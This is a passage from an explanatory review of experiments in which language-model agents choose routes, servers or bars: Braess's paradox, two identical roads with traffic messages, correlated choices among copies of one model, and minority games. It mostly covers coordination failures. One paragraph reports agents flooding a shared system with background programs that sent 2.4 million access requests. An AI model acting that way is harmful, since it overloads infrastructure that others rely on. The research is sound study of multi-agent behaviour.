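Seeing regrets hardly helped agents choose between two identical roads, which suggests that regrets don't improve strategic reasoning in general. In full chats, the spread in the number of agents on a road went from 7.3 to 6.7 with regrets when agents saw everyone's actions, and from 7.2 to 8.0 when they saw only their own. In summaries, the spread fell slightly in both cases. After a split of 17 to 1, all 17 agents on the busy road have a regret of 150, so if they all act on it, they all switch roads. Regret helps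 when everyone's best choice is the same route, and Goodyear and colleagues limit their claim to games in which some actions are better than others.

Reacting only to the previous round can't fully explain the low numbers on the bridge, because taking the bridge is the best reply to any previous round. Agents must also be making mistakes when they compare the routes. One agent in the group with 4.74 on the bridge avoided every route that begins with O–L because that link was congested, and was drawn to O-R-D because nobody had used it. Suppose 13 agents had taken O-L-D and five the bridge. The link O–L would then cost 180, its maximum, and look like one to avoid. But for an agent leaving O-L-D, the bridge route would cost 180 + 60 = 240, while O-R-D would cost 210 + 60 = 270, because its first link costs 210 even with nobody on it.

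If many agents make this mistake together, the crowd will move back and forth between the two outer routes. In this group, the numbers on the outer routes varied by 6.6 and 6.9 agents, while the number on the bridge varied by only 2.5, so the outer routes must have filled and emptied in turn.

The reason summaries help is less clear. Before running the experiment, Goodyear and colleagues pointed to research showing that language models use information less well in long prompts. But the full-chat agents that were shown regrets and only their own actions also had prompts full of old replies, and at least 17 of them took the bridge. Another possible explanation is that an agent that has already argued several times for leaving the crowded route sees those arguments in its prompt and repeats them. Adding the old replies to a summary, or deleting them from a full chat, would separate the two explanations,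 but the experiment did neither.

### Would other models behave in the same way?

The experiment used one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and one set of link costs. Goodyear and colleagues ran each learning algorithm 50 times but don't report how many times they ran the language-model groups, so it is hard to know how much the eight averages would change if the experiment were repeated. They suggested testing reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were much more expensive to run at the time. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repetition of the Braess game with a newer model, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

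The closest later experiment, by Ezaki and colleagues, uses two identical roads and no bridge. It casts doubt on the finding that agents are steadier when they see less about others. In one condition, GPT-5.4 mini agents saw only their own roads and travel times for the last five days. About 99% changed roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with 60 if the agents had split evenly. When agents also saw the previous day's travel times on both roads, 66% switched and the average fell to 71 minutes.

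In Goodyear and colleagues' experiment, the group most like the agents that saw only their own trips was the one given summaries, payoffs and only their own actions. Its estimated cost on two roads was 306, about what choosing by coin toss would give. The two experiments differ in the model, the number of agents and the length of the history, and Ezaki and colleagues also asked their agents to consider how other drivers might react. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so advice about how much history to show an agent may not carry over from one model and prompt to another.

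Large swings also occur on other networks. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 on three standard test networks, the largest of which represents Sioux Falls with 76 links. A single agent, rather than one per driver, decided what percentage of the drivers between two places should take each route. Each day it received the travel times on all of these routes, and its prompt contained the whole conversation so far.

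Sun and Li measured the share of total travel time that drivers would save if they could all move to the fastest routes without slowing those routes down. This share is zero at a Wardrop equilibrium. They tried two ways of asking the model for new percentages. In five of the six combinations of method and network, the share was still swinging after 50 days. In the sixth, on the Sioux Falls network, it settled at around 2%.

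Sun and Li then asked the model only which routes should get more traffic, and used a formula to shift traffic to them in amounts that shrank each day. Traffic came close to equilibrium within about ten days on all three networks. The model could evidently recognise good routes, but it moved too much traffic at once when it set the percentages itself. As with multiplicative weights, whether traffic settled depended on the size of the steps. Traffic settled even with the full conversation in the prompt, which is another reason to doubt that long transcripts alone explain GPT-4o's swings.

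Theory predicts that better reasoning by each agent would make the group worse off in the Braess game. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that predict the others' next moves and choose their own best reply will eventually come close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Braess game, a model that calculates reliably should take the bridge in round 1 and keep taking it, at a cost of 360, a worse result than GPT-4o's in any of the eight conditions.

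Repeating the game does not lead selfish agents to cooperate, because they know that there are exactly 40 rounds. No agent has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before cannot earn any later reward, and the same argument applies back to the first round. But *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* reports cooperative outcomes, which shows that models do not always follow this logic.

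Newer models might also reason that the other agents are copies of themselves, but this would help only if they randomised. If all 18 copies must take the same route, the bridge is still the best one, since either outer route would cost each of them 390. But if each took the bridge with about 18% probability and otherwise tossed a coin between the outer routes, their average cost would be 302. Small models did poorly in the team games of Sinishaw and colleagues, which gives some reason to doubt that models would manage this.

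## Can language-model agents balance two identical roads?

Unlike in the Braess network, the better of two identical roads is the one that fewer other agents choose. Ezaki and colleagues studied how a public traffic message affects this choice and found that adding one sentence to the message raised the average trip from 64 to 95 minutes.

The main experiment used 50 agents on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode off. Each run lasted 60 rounds, and there were ten runs for each of four messages. As a benchmark, the average trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly between the roads and 60.8 minutes if each agent chooses by coin toss.

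### Four traffic messages

The prompt describes the game as a weekday commute in which a nearly empty road takes about 20 minutes, one with half of the drivers about 60, and one with almost everyone about 100. It also gives each agent a mild temperament, such as being relaxed about slow days. Each agent's road on the first day is random. After that, each agent sees its own last five trips and the day's message.

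In some runs, the agents got no traffic report. In others, they got the previous day's travel times for both roads, or a tip naming the road that had been less crowded that day. The last version added a warning to the tip that "many drivers are expected to see this same information and switch", so the road might become congested.

| Message | Agents taking yesterday's emptier road | Agents changing roads each day | Imbalance | Average trip (minutes) |
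|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96% | 99% | 0.48 | 96 |
| Yesterday's times | 69% | 66% | 0.23 | 71 |
| Tip | 54% | 71% | 0.13 | 64 |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 7% | 0.47 | 95 |
| Coin tosses (theory) | 50% | 50% | 0.06 | 60.8 |

Without a report, the agents moved back and forth between the roads together. One run began with 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other, and a day later the numbers had reversed. The next morning all 29 agents on the slower road left it and 19 of the 21 on the faster road stayed, so 48 ended up on the same road. From then on almost everyone changed roads every morning. Simultaneous best replies produce the same swing, although these agents never saw the other road's travel time. They switched together because nearly all of them had the same slow trip on the same day.

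The few agents on the emptier road also switched roads every morning, even though their last trip had been fast, so they kept avoiding the crowd. In one run the split was about 46 to 4 nearly every day, and the run's averages imply that largely the same four agents travelled in 26 minutes each day while the other 46 took 94.

Publishing yesterday's times made the swings smaller, since about three in ten agents now took the road that had been slower. The simulated learners that Ezaki and colleagues used for comparison reacted in the opposite way, averaging 61 minutes without a report and 91 with one. These learners' estimates differ when they rely on their own trips, but a published figure pushes all the estimates in the same direction at once. Klügl and Bazzan (2004), in *Route Decision Behaviour in a Commuting Scenario*, found similar results for simulated commuters who receive a forecast.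 Traffic did not settle into equilibrium when a large share of drivers reacted to the forecast, and it became steadier when drivers had some tolerance for forecasts that were less than ideal.

The tip alone gave the shortest trips. With the warning, about 48 of the 50 agents took the same road day after day, though that road varied from run to run. The warning lengthened the average trip by 27 to 32 minutes in all ten pairs of runs with the same starting conditions. A sign test, corrected for the study's two main hypotheses, gives a p-value of 0.004. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs with the warning to round 100, none of the groups escaped the jam.

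### A forecast that defeats itself

An agent in this crowd could save more than an hour by switching alone, as the 47:3 split in the scoring example showed, so the jam is not a Nash equilibrium. The warning is a reason to stay only if many others switch the same day, which at a 47:3 split means at least 22 of the other 46 agents on the crowded road. On a typical day, only about two of the 50 agents took the emptier road.

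Those two usually went straight back. In matching runs with 20 agents, an agent's probability of changing roads was 3% after a slow trip and 100% after a fast one, the reverse of what learning from experience would produce. In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, and 55% mentioned the agent's own slow trips. Many agents evidently took their slow trips into account and still expected the other road to be worse. The 89% and 55% figures come from a keyword search of one-sentence explanations, which may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

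The message names the emptier road and forecasts that many drivers will switch to it. The forecast is wrong every day because the agents respond by staying away, which also keeps the named road emptier. An agent could have noticed this from its own record, since a trip of 95 minutes is possible only if hardly anyone has left its road. But agents that saw all their past trips, instead of the last five, still stayed in the jam. So did agents whose record also listed which road each past message had named, and their trips averaged almost 100 minutes.

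*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem of forecasts that change behavior to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public reacts to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can take this reaction into account. Suppose a service announces that a share q of drivers will take road A, and a share g(q) then does. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if g has no jumps, at least one forecast must equal its outcome.

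This proves that an accurate forecast exists but gives no practical way to find it. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can efficiently learn forecasts that are right on average, even if the reaction has jumps and the forecaster does not know it in advance. Such forecasts may still be useless. Suppose all drivers take road A when the forecast for A is below half, and road B otherwise. No single forecast comes true, but a service that announces 49% or 51% at random is right on average, because road A carries everyone on half of the days and nobody on the rest. All drivers still crowd onto one road every day, so accuracy is a poor test of a traffic message.

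The prompt's request to consider other drivers' reactions may have contributed to the jam, perhaps by making the warning more persuasive. It cannot have caused the jam by itself, because agents that received the tip without the warning had the same request and averaged 64 minutes. Agents running the same model can also crowd together without such a request. In the pilot by Chong and colleagues, which used a neutral prompt, agents running the stronger of two Gemini models did worse than the others once they made up just over half of the group.

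### Splitting the lost time into bias and variation

The groups without a report and the groups with the warning lost about the same amount of time, but for very different reasons, which a short calculation can separate. Let f be the share of agents that take the previous day's emptier road. The earlier formula for a day's average trip, 60 + 160 · (f − ½)² minutes, also works for f, because the shares on the two roads are equally far from one half.

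Over many days, the average of (f − ½)² equals the squared distance of the mean of f from one half, plus the variance of f. This gives

average trip = 60 + 160 · (mean of f − ½)² + 160 · (variance of f)

The middle term is the loss from bias, a steady tendency to follow or avoid the road that was emptier the day before. The last term is the loss from day-to-day variation in that tendency. The day after an exact tie is left out because neither road was emptier.

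| Message | Minutes lost to bias | Minutes lost to variation |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 34.1 | 0.1 |
| Yesterday's times | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Tip | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Tip and warning | 34.1 | 0.2 |
| Coin tosses (theory) | 0 | 0.8 |

Without a report, 96% of agents took the road that had been emptier the day before, and with the warning, 4% did. These shares are equally far from an even split, so they lead to the same travel time. The means over the ten runs are almost identical, at about 94 minutes, and the figures of 96 and 95 minutes differ only because they are medians.

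Even in the best condition, the split between the roads varied more than it would have if the agents had chosen independently. When 50 agents choose independently with the same fixed probability, this variation adds at most 0.8 minutes of travel time. With the tip it added 4.2 minutes, about five times as much. The mean share on the named road was close to one half because the group favoured that road on some days and the other road on other days.

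The formula follows from the travel times alone and holds however the agents behave, so it cannot explain why they leaned one way. The result also depends on measuring f relative to yesterday's traffic. If f were the share on a fixed road, such as Route A, the daily swings without a report would count entirely as variation.

### Changing the message, or who receives it

To test whether jams last 100 rounds because the group can no longer break a habit, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times in round 31 of some new runs. Between 96% and 100% of agents then took the road that had been almost empty. This moved the jam to the other road, and trips took 94 to 100 minutes that day. The swings then died down, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50, about the same as in groups that had seen travel times from the start.

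The opposite change took effect immediately. On the first day with the warning, no agent in any of the five runs took the named road, so all 50 shared the other one. The current message therefore mattered more than the group's past. But the change replaced the whole message, so it does not show what removing only the warning sentence would do.

In other runs the agents received both kinds of information. Adding yesterday's times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the tip alone raised it from 64 to 80. In both cases, more agents chose the emptier road when they saw the times. Their share rose only from 4% to 13% with the warning, which helped slightly, but from 54% to 82% with the tip, so too many agents switched and the crowd swung between the roads.

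Travel times draw agents to the emptier road and the warning keeps them away from it, so giving each message to part of the group can balance the two roads. Ezaki and colleagues gave some agents the tip and the warning, and gave the rest yesterday's travel times.

| Agents warned, out of 50 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 19 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip (minutes) | 71 | 67 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 95 |

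A simple estimate assumes that agents react to their own message as they would if everyone had received it. Under that assumption, 69.5% of unwarned agents and 3.8% of warned agents take yesterday's emptier road, so the agents split about evenly between the roads when 30% are warned. In the experiment, trips were shortest with 12 of 50 agents warned (24%) and, in groups of 20, with five warned (25%). The next number tested in groups of 50 was 19 (38%), so the best share could well be close to 30%.

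The estimated travel times are too low, though, partly because the estimate ignores day-to-day variation. With 12 warned agents, it predicts 60.2 minutes, but the actual figure was 63.5. The best mixture was also hardly better than sending the bare tip to everyone, which gave 64.4 minutes. The right share depends on how strongly the model reacts to each message, so a traffic service would have to measure it again for every new model.

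### Other models, and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also tried GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning, and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as the fastest and most cost-effective of its GPT-6 models. Each figure in the table is an average of five runs with 50 agents.

| Model and setting | Took the named road: tip | Took the named road: tip and warning | Average trip: tip | Average trip: tip and warning |
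|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 56% | 4% | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 69% | 26% | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 58% | 21% | 62 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24% | 13% | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 35% | 19% | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 5% | 7% | 92 | 90 |

The warning made agents less likely to take the named road in every row but the last. For Claude and Gemini it added only three to five minutes, mainly because they already did badly with the tip alone, when only about a quarter of their agents took the named road. The warning increased the time lost to bias by 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but it also made their behaviour steadier, which reduced the time lost to variation by 9.8 and 5.4 minutes.

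A run counts as frozen if one road stays jammed and at most 20% of agents switch roads per day. No Claude or Gemini run met this definition, partly because of where the threshold lies. In three of the five warned Claude runs, between 20.5% and 20.9% of agents switched per day, and the roads were almost as unevenly used as in the frozen GPT runs.

Publishing travel times did not help these two models either. In a small test with two runs per model, trips averaged 73 minutes without a report and 83 with yesterday's times. GPT-5.4 mini's trips had been shorter with yesterday's times, so the ranking of the four messages differs between models.

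Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini considerably. With medium reasoning effort and the bare tip, trips averaged 62 minutes, the shortest of any language-model group in the study. The warning still lengthened trips in all ten pairs of runs with reasoning, but no group froze. Warned agents did slightly worse at medium effort than at low effort.

Reasoning made GPT-6 Luna perform much worse. With medium effort, the model's default, all ten groups froze, including the five that received no warning. A developer who kept the default settings could therefore cause a jam with an ordinary traffic tip. Luna's reasoning apparently supplied the warning when the prompt did not. In one run with the bare tip, 88% of Luna's reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning.

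One possible explanation is how many steps ahead the agents think. An agent may follow the tip, avoid the named road because it expects others to follow the tip, or take that road after all because it expects others to avoid it. If all agents stop at the same step, they end up on the same road, no matter how many steps ahead they think. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also used only small, inexpensive models, so it is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do better.

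### People on the same roads

For comparison, Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online and put them in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip and warning, in the same words the agents saw. The players could also see their own last five trips, and had 10 to 15 seconds to make each decision. They earned a fixed £4.50 and a bonus of up to £2 for short trips.

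People's trips averaged 62.0 minutes with the travel-time message and 61.8 with the warning. If 20 players each chose a road by coin toss, the average would be 62.0. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel-time message and 96 with the warning. With only six groups per message, the experiment cannot rule out a small effect of the warning on people. But the estimated change in imbalance was −0.005 for people (95% interval −0.016 to +0.006), while imbalance in the agent groups rose by more than 0.2.

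Some people, however, usually took the road that had been emptier the day before and others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits, so they were not choosing at random. The share of days on which a person took that road had a standard deviation of about 0.26 across people, compared with the 0.09 expected if everyone had chosen it with the same probability. A person's share in the first half of the game also correlated strongly with their share in the second half (0.73 and 0.81 for the two messages). Among the warned agents, 98 of 100 took the named road on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 11 of 120 warned people.

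Many people reasoned like the agents. Of the 119 who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 47 said they usually took the road that looked slower because they expected other drivers to switch. But 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and the two habits roughly cancelled out. Such a mix of habits can balance the roads slightly better than coin tosses, because the split between the roads varies less from day to day when habits are fixed. If people with habits this varied chose independently, their trips would average about 61.5 minutes.

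People and agents played under different conditions, so the comparison does not show that people are better at this game. People were not told to anticipate others' reactions. They also had money at stake, whereas the agents were told to think about travel times but not explicitly told to keep their own trips short. Giving both groups the same instructions and incentives would show how much these differences matter.

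### When people and agents share the roads

In a further experiment, another 240 people shared the two roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents. They played in 24 groups of 20, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents, and every player received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. The agents did not know that they were playing with people. The table also includes the earlier groups made up entirely of people or of agents.

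| Agents and people | Average trip, whole group | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | People taking the named road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – | 51% |
| 5 and 15 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 and 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 and 5 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |
| 20 and 0 | 96 | – | 96 | – |

The agents behaved as before and took the named road at most 2% of the time on average. Because there were only five agents, the 15 people could offset their uneven use of the roads. The emptier road then changed about every other day, so avoiding the named road did not particularly harm the agents.

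With ten agents on one road, traffic would have been balanced if all ten people had taken the other. On a typical day, about one person in six joined the agents instead, which slowed the agents' road and sped up the other. As a result, the agents' trips averaged nine minutes longer than the people's.

With 15 agents, the five people could no longer balance the roads. Even if all five took the emptier road, the split would be 15 to 5, with trips of 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people. The actual averages were close, at 80.2 and 43.5. By choosing the faster road for themselves, the people did about as much as they could for the group.

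People seem to have learned this from their own trips. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people taking the named road rose from 62% in rounds 2 to 5 to 95% in rounds 31 to 40. Across all the mixed groups, people switched after 73% of slow days and 22% of fast ones, compared with 47% and 43% in the all-human groups with the warning. They did not need to know how many agents there were, and most had little idea. Their guesses of the agents' share averaged 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

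The planned statistical test compared groups of 5 and 15 agents in eight sets. Imbalance was higher with 15 agents in all eight, which gives a p-value of 0.004 if the sets are independent. But some players were recruited at the same time. When Ezaki and colleagues allowed for this in two ways, the p-value rose to 0.06 and 0.25, the lowest values possible with so few independent units. They had also seen earlier results when they authorised the last six groups, and they filled the groups that needed the most people first, so the groups may have differed in more than the number of agents.

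The game's arithmetic is more convincing than this test. When 15 of 20 players take the same road, imbalance is at least 0.25 whatever the other five do, and it averaged 0.26 in these groups. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agents keep avoiding the named road, which they did in all eight groups with 15 agents.

These groups averaged 71 minutes, compared with 96 for agents playing alone, but the gain was very unequal. At a split of 15 to 5, an agent on the busier road that switched alone would have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44. Ezaki and colleagues point out that if an agent's delays fall on the person it acts for, people who delegate the choice would be worse off than people who choose for themselves. They did not test this with real clients, since their game assigned travel times only to seats.

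## What happens when all the agents run on the same model?

Human drivers have different habits, which partly cancel out when they choose between the two roads. Agents that run on the same model and read the same prompt all have the same probability of taking each road, so their choices differ only by chance. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same model, so their choices are correlated.

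Much of the theory comes from research on hiring. In a model that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published in 2021, firms rank the same candidates, and each firm uses either a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate, human adviser. The algorithm can be the best choice for every firm and still leave the firms worse off as a group, because they all make the same mistakes. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, under mild assumptions about the rankings, the best possible total value of the hires is at most twice the total in the worst equilibrium. This result offers little reassurance about routing experiments, where the experimenter chooses the model for every agent and the jams are not equilibria.

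### What correlation costs on two roads

In the 50-agent game of Ezaki and colleagues, the average trip takes 60 + 160 · (p − ½)² minutes, where p is the share of agents on road A. Suppose that there are N agents, that each takes road A half the time over many days and runs, and that any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ. Count a choice of road A as 1 and a choice of road B as 0. Each choice then has a variance of ¼, any two choices have a covariance of ρ/4, and p is the average of all N choices. This gives

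variance of p = (1/N²) · [ N · ¼ + N(N − 1) · ρ/4 ]

Since p averages one half, its variance is also the expected value of (p − ½)². Multiplying by 160 gives

expected trip = 60 + 40/N + 40(1 − 1/N) · ρ minutes

The term 40/N is the cost of chance imbalances, and the last term is the cost of choosing alike.

| Correlation ρ | Average trip, 50 agents (minutes) | Average trip, 1,000 agents (minutes) |
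|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| 0.25 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| 0.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

A larger crowd makes chance imbalances negligible but hardly reduces the delay caused by correlation between agents. By this formula, the trips of about 64 minutes with the traffic tip alone imply a correlation of about 0.1, and the 95-minute trips with the added warning imply nearly 0.9. The correlation was about zero for the human groups.

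An average of exactly 60 minutes requires an even split every day, and therefore a slightly negative correlation between the agents' choices (ρ = −1/49 with 50 agents). Agents with identical prompts cannot achieve this. The shared prompt sets each agent's probability q of taking road A that day, and each agent then chooses independently. Their choices are correlated only when q varies from day to day, so ρ is four times the variance of q and cannot be negative. The best case is q = ½ every day, the mixed equilibrium in which every agent tosses a fair coin, but they then split 25:25 on only about 11% of days. If q is instead 90% on half of the days and 10% on the others, ρ is 0.64 and the average trip takes 86 minutes.

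Repeating the game could, in principle, keep the agents from crowding onto one road. After the first day, some agents have a record of taking road A and others of taking road B, so their prompts differ. If the first split were even and every agent then stayed on its road, the split would last. But the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' study started on random roads and saw their own past trips, and in several conditions they still ended up crowding together.

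### Copies agree even when they should differ

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of a model make the same choice and whether incentives change this. The researchers asked 16 language models and 301 people questions across 12 topics, such as to name a city, a colour or a month. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In another, the instructions promised a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in a third, for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition, with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

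| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Pairs across all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models adjusted their answers in the right direction but started from a much higher level of agreement. This helped them match and made it harder for them to differ. Their written reasoning was usually sensible. When they had to differ, they mostly reasoned about choosing something obscure, but a copy that reasoned the same way could choose the same obscure answer.

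The models could find other valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement in the third task by only two percentage points.

Choosing between two identical roads is a harder test than naming a city, because the copies have only two options and can't avoid each other by picking an obscure one. Even if two copies each toss a fair coin, they choose the same road half the time.

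### Two servers and a number without instructions

Agents do worse by agreeing when the option they agree on has limited room. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one computing job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A failed and later recovered with room for six jobs per round, while B always had room for two. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as down after the recovery.

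In the clearest test, nine agents each have one unfinished job and one round left, and all see the same true record of a job that succeeded at A. A can finish six jobs and B can finish two, so eight are finished if at least six agents choose A and at least two choose B. If every agent chooses A independently with the same probability, the best expected result is 7.40 jobs, at a probability of about 74%. If all nine choose A, only six jobs are finished and B is unused. This is not an equilibrium, because any agent that switched to B would be certain to succeed, compared with a six in nine chance at A.

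Four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to the larger server, A. These included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both at medium reasoning effort. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the opposite problem and sent about two thirds of its requests to the smaller server.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. They drew 24 numbers and showed each one to nine agents. In one version, the nine agents with the same number formed a group. In the other, they were split among nine groups, so that no two agents in a group had the same number. Both versions used the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were assigned to groups.

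| Model | Jobs finished: no number | Jobs finished: same number within the group | Jobs finished: different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both versions with numbers: 160 of 216 when the agents in a group shared a number and 158 of 216 when their numbers differed. But with a shared number, agents in the same group mostly chose the same server. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of their requests to B, which had room for only two. Counting only how often agents chose each server would miss this difference.

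In a related test, Sol never chose B when its unexplained number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was 0.7 or higher. Sol had turned the number into a rule that spread the jobs in close to the right proportion. Haiku and Luna hardly used the number.

The experiment also supports the assumption that copies with the same prompt act like independent draws. Ezaki and colleagues estimated the probability of each choice from 11 groups, then used it to predict how many jobs the twelfth would finish if the copies chose independently. In the conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by only 0.056 jobs. The copies could therefore crowd onto A without influencing one another.

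Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a cruder failure on shared infrastructure. Agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one job for every 20,000 requests.

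Anthropic presents this as an example of what happens when agents act alike, but it does not report the number of agents or compare them with a mixed group. Similarity may not be the main cause. If asking more often improves an agent's own chances, every agent has a reason to do it regardless of what the others do, as with the bridge in Braess's paradox, so a group of different models might also overload the system.

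### Crowded bars

Copies of the same model can come to behave differently when they play a game repeatedly. A standard setting for studying this is the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it is not too full. Each person decides separately whether to go, knowing how many people went on previous nights.

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. The agents ran on the same model and started without memories, but they kept their own notes and could talk to others nearby. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. Agents inside the bar stayed there 76% of the time when it was comfortable and 42% when it was crowded. Their different positions, conversations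 and notes evidently kept them from all doing the same thing. However, the prompt gave the agents no goal or payoff, so there is no equilibrium to compare them with.

The claim that more capable agents overload a resource more often comes from other El Farol studies. In one, Mori and Johnson found that larger models did worse than smaller ones in groups of four agents with room for two. But the agents also had different personalities, each described in a sentence or two of the prompt, and these mattered far more than model size. When three large-model agents competed for a single place, they overloaded it in 25% of rounds if all had a cautious personality and in 89% if all had an optimistic one. If each agent had tossed a coin, the figure would have been 50%. Even agents told to do the opposite of most people overloaded it in 70% of rounds. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the mix of personalities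 may have differed between large and small models, which could explain the whole difference in their results.

Another of their figures is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate for large models. They sort agents into three types. Of the 20 large-model agents in groups of four, 19 belong to a type whose members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. If these groups overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, their members must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average, since every overload involves at least three of the four. Those 19 agents would raise the average for their type above 21% even if its other 23 members never took part in an overload. Both figures can be right only if they come from different runs.

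*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) makes a broader claim, based on seven agents running very small models such as GPT-2. Each model predicts the next attendance from recent attendance, and a program turns the prediction into the agent's probability of using the resource. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest "identical" agents did. Johnson therefore recommends cheap identical software when resources are scarce.

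The comparison does not support this advice. The simplest agents in effect toss coins weighted by the ratio of capacity to group size, a ratio the other agents did not know. By Johnson's own calculation, identical agents that learn do worst of all when resources are scarce, because all seven can herd together. The results show that well-calibrated coin tosses are hard to beat and give a reason to avoid identical agents that learn.

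### A stronger model that loses its advantage

The Minority Game more closely resembles the choice between two roads. In Chong and colleagues' version, each of 11 agents gains a point for choosing the less crowded side and loses one otherwise. The researchers varied how many agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All agents saw which side had won in each of the last three rounds and their own recent choices and payoffs.

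| Agents on Pro, out of 11 | Average payoff per round, Pro | Average payoff per round, Flash-Lite | Correlation between Pro agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | – |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | 0.16 |

If all 11 agents tossed coins, each would lose 0.25 per round on average, because the losing side is always the larger one. The Flash-Lite groups did about as well, and the all-Pro groups did clearly worse. The correlation between agents was close to zero in the Flash-Lite groups and 0.16 in the all-Pro groups. On the two roads, a correlation of 0.16 would raise the average trip of 50 agents to 67 minutes.

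Chong and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A single Pro agent can gain by detecting which side the others slightly favour and choosing the opposite one. Six Pro agents that follow the same rule are a majority by themselves, so they crowd the side they choose, and the Flash-Lite agents benefit. From the behaviour of each language model, Chong and colleagues predicted that Pro agents would lose their advantage once they made up 14% of the group, and the measured figure was 13%.

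That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the data allow predictions anywhere between 7% and 25%. The lone Pro agent's advantage of 0.11 is also smaller than its standard error of 0.13, so it could be due to chance. The loss at six agents is larger and appeared in both runs. But Chong and colleagues calculated that six agents following a shared rule unrelated to the others' behaviour would lose almost as much, so the loss doesn't require any skill at predicting what the others will do.

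### The same facts in different words

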